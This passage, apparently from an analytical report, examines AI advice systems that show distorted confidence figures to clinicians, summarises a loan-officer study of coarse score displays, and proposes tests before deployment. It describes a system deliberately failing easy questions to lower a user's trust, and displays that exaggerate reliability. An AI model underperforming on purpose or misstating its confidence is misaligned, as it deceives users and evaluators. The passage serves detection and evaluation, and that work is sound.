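Distortion also makes it harder for users to improve. A clinician who sees 96% and finds that the advice is right 88% of the time learns that the system exaggerates, and may start demanding 99%. The developer must then exaggerate more. If the figures were accurate, the clinician could learn that advice shown at 88% is right 88% of the time, and a colleague could explain why that is good enough. A clinic can get much of the benefit honestly by showing the true figure next to the threshold. This won't persuade every clinician, but those who still refuse may have information about the patient that the system lacks.

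### Saying less instead of something false

Dreyfuss and Hoong propose a different remedy, calibrated coarsening, which replaces a detailed score with a few broad but true messages, such as whether the score is above or below a cut-off. This can help because people often misjudge advice in only part of the score's range. If someone wrongly rejects advice with a score of 88% but accepts it at 98%, a single message covering both scores might lead them to accept the advice in both cases.

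They prove that if the designer knows a person's private information and that person's beliefs are biased, the best two-message display always does better than the full score. A designer who doesn't know this information can usually get close to the best cut-off by choosing the score at which someone with no other information should act.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with about 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who each made 60 decisions about real loan applications. The applications came from a lender's records, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which made the two errors equally costly and the recommended cut-off 50%. Those who saw only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those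 with no AI. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% produced less accurate decisions. When participants could choose what to see, more than half preferred a two-message signal or no AI to the exact score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that a concurrent fact-checking study by Agarwal and others, with online participants, found no benefit over full disclosure. The loan specialists' own reading of an application added no information beyond the AI's score. A clinician who has examined the patient often does have something to add, and a broad message makes it harder to combine that knowledge with the AI's advice. The gains were nearly four times as large for men as for women. The researchers estimate that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a different cut-off.

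The experiment also didn't test unequal losses from over-reliance and under-reliance. The table below gives the avoidable loss per 100 patients for three clinicians, with the advice's reliability again spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Each clinician judges a broad message by the average reliability of the advice it covers.

| What the clinician sees | Ratio 4 to 1, wrongly requires 95% | Ratio 4 to 1, correctly requires 80% | Ratio 19 to 1, correctly requires 95% |
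|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it is above 80% | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Whether it is above 91% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| A false 96% for everything above 80% | 0 | 0 | 45 |

A cut-off of 80%, the right one for somebody with no other information, is the worst display for the clinician who is too strict. Advice above that cut-off is 90% reliable on average, which is still short of the 95% this clinician requires, so they refer everyone. Similarly, in Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, when people give the AI's score far too little weight, the designer has to raise the cut-off before they will act on the message. A cut-off of 91% cuts the strict clinician's loss almost in half, but it creates a loss for the clinician who was already choosing correctly. Among clinicians with a ratio of 4 to 1, this cut-off does better than the exact probability only if more than 54% are too strict.

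Coarsening never does as much damage here as the false 96% does at 19 to 1. But a true message can still work against the user, as the vendor's broad but accurate 80% label did. The effect depends on whose loss the designer used to choose the cut-off.

### Testing for the incentive before deployment

The easiest test doesn't require a trained system. A developer takes the loss and a simulated user, replaces the accurate probability with a range of others, and sees which produces the lowest loss. If a false figure gives the lowest loss even for a user who reasons correctly, believes the displayed figure and shares the loss's weights, the formula is at fault, as with direction weighting. If this happens only for users who are too strict or too lenient, the developer should first try to correct their threshold. The developer can then repeat the calculation with the vendor's weights and then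 with the patient's. If the best display changes, somebody has to decide before training whose weights the system will use.

To detect mixing in an existing system, which this test doesn't do, an evaluator can compare an ideal user's loss when they see the display with their loss when they see the system's internal estimates. For the vendor's calibrated system, these losses are 70 and 32.5, even though the system would pass an ordinary calibration check. A clinic that can't get the internal estimates could check whether advice marked 80% is equally reliable for different groups of patients. A large difference between stable and frail patients would show that the label omits useful information, but not whether the vendor intended this.

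Arghal and colleagues' comparison of confidence inside and outside the game can also be used as a test. An evaluator asks for the same probabilities with and without mentioning fees, stakes or future use, then checks whether the probabilities change and whether they still separate right answers from wrong ones. This catches incentives that come from the situation, but it can miss incentives built in by training, because those would affect both sets of probabilities. Outside the game, the language model's average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The comparison can't explain that gap, but checking the probabilities against outcomes would at least reveal it.

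When a user's trust carries over from one question to the next, an evaluator can give the system the same easy questions twice, once alone and once before a set of high-stakes questions. If the system makes more mistakes on the easy questions when high-stakes ones follow, it may be lowering the user's trust deliberately. The evaluator should repeat the test many times, because a system that fails on purpose once in 50 questions is hard to distinguish from one that makes mistakes by accident.

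A developer can also tell test users exactly how the display works and measure the loss again. A method that doesn't mislead users should keep most of its benefit. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model assumes the designer announces the disclosure rule, and the loan specialists saw the cut-off in the message itself. The false 96% would fail this test. Once the over-strict clinician learned that 96% meant "anything above 80%", they would treat it as an average probability of 90% and refer every patient. Their avoidable loss would then be 20 units per 100 patients, compared with 11.3 if the system had shown the exact probabilities from the start.
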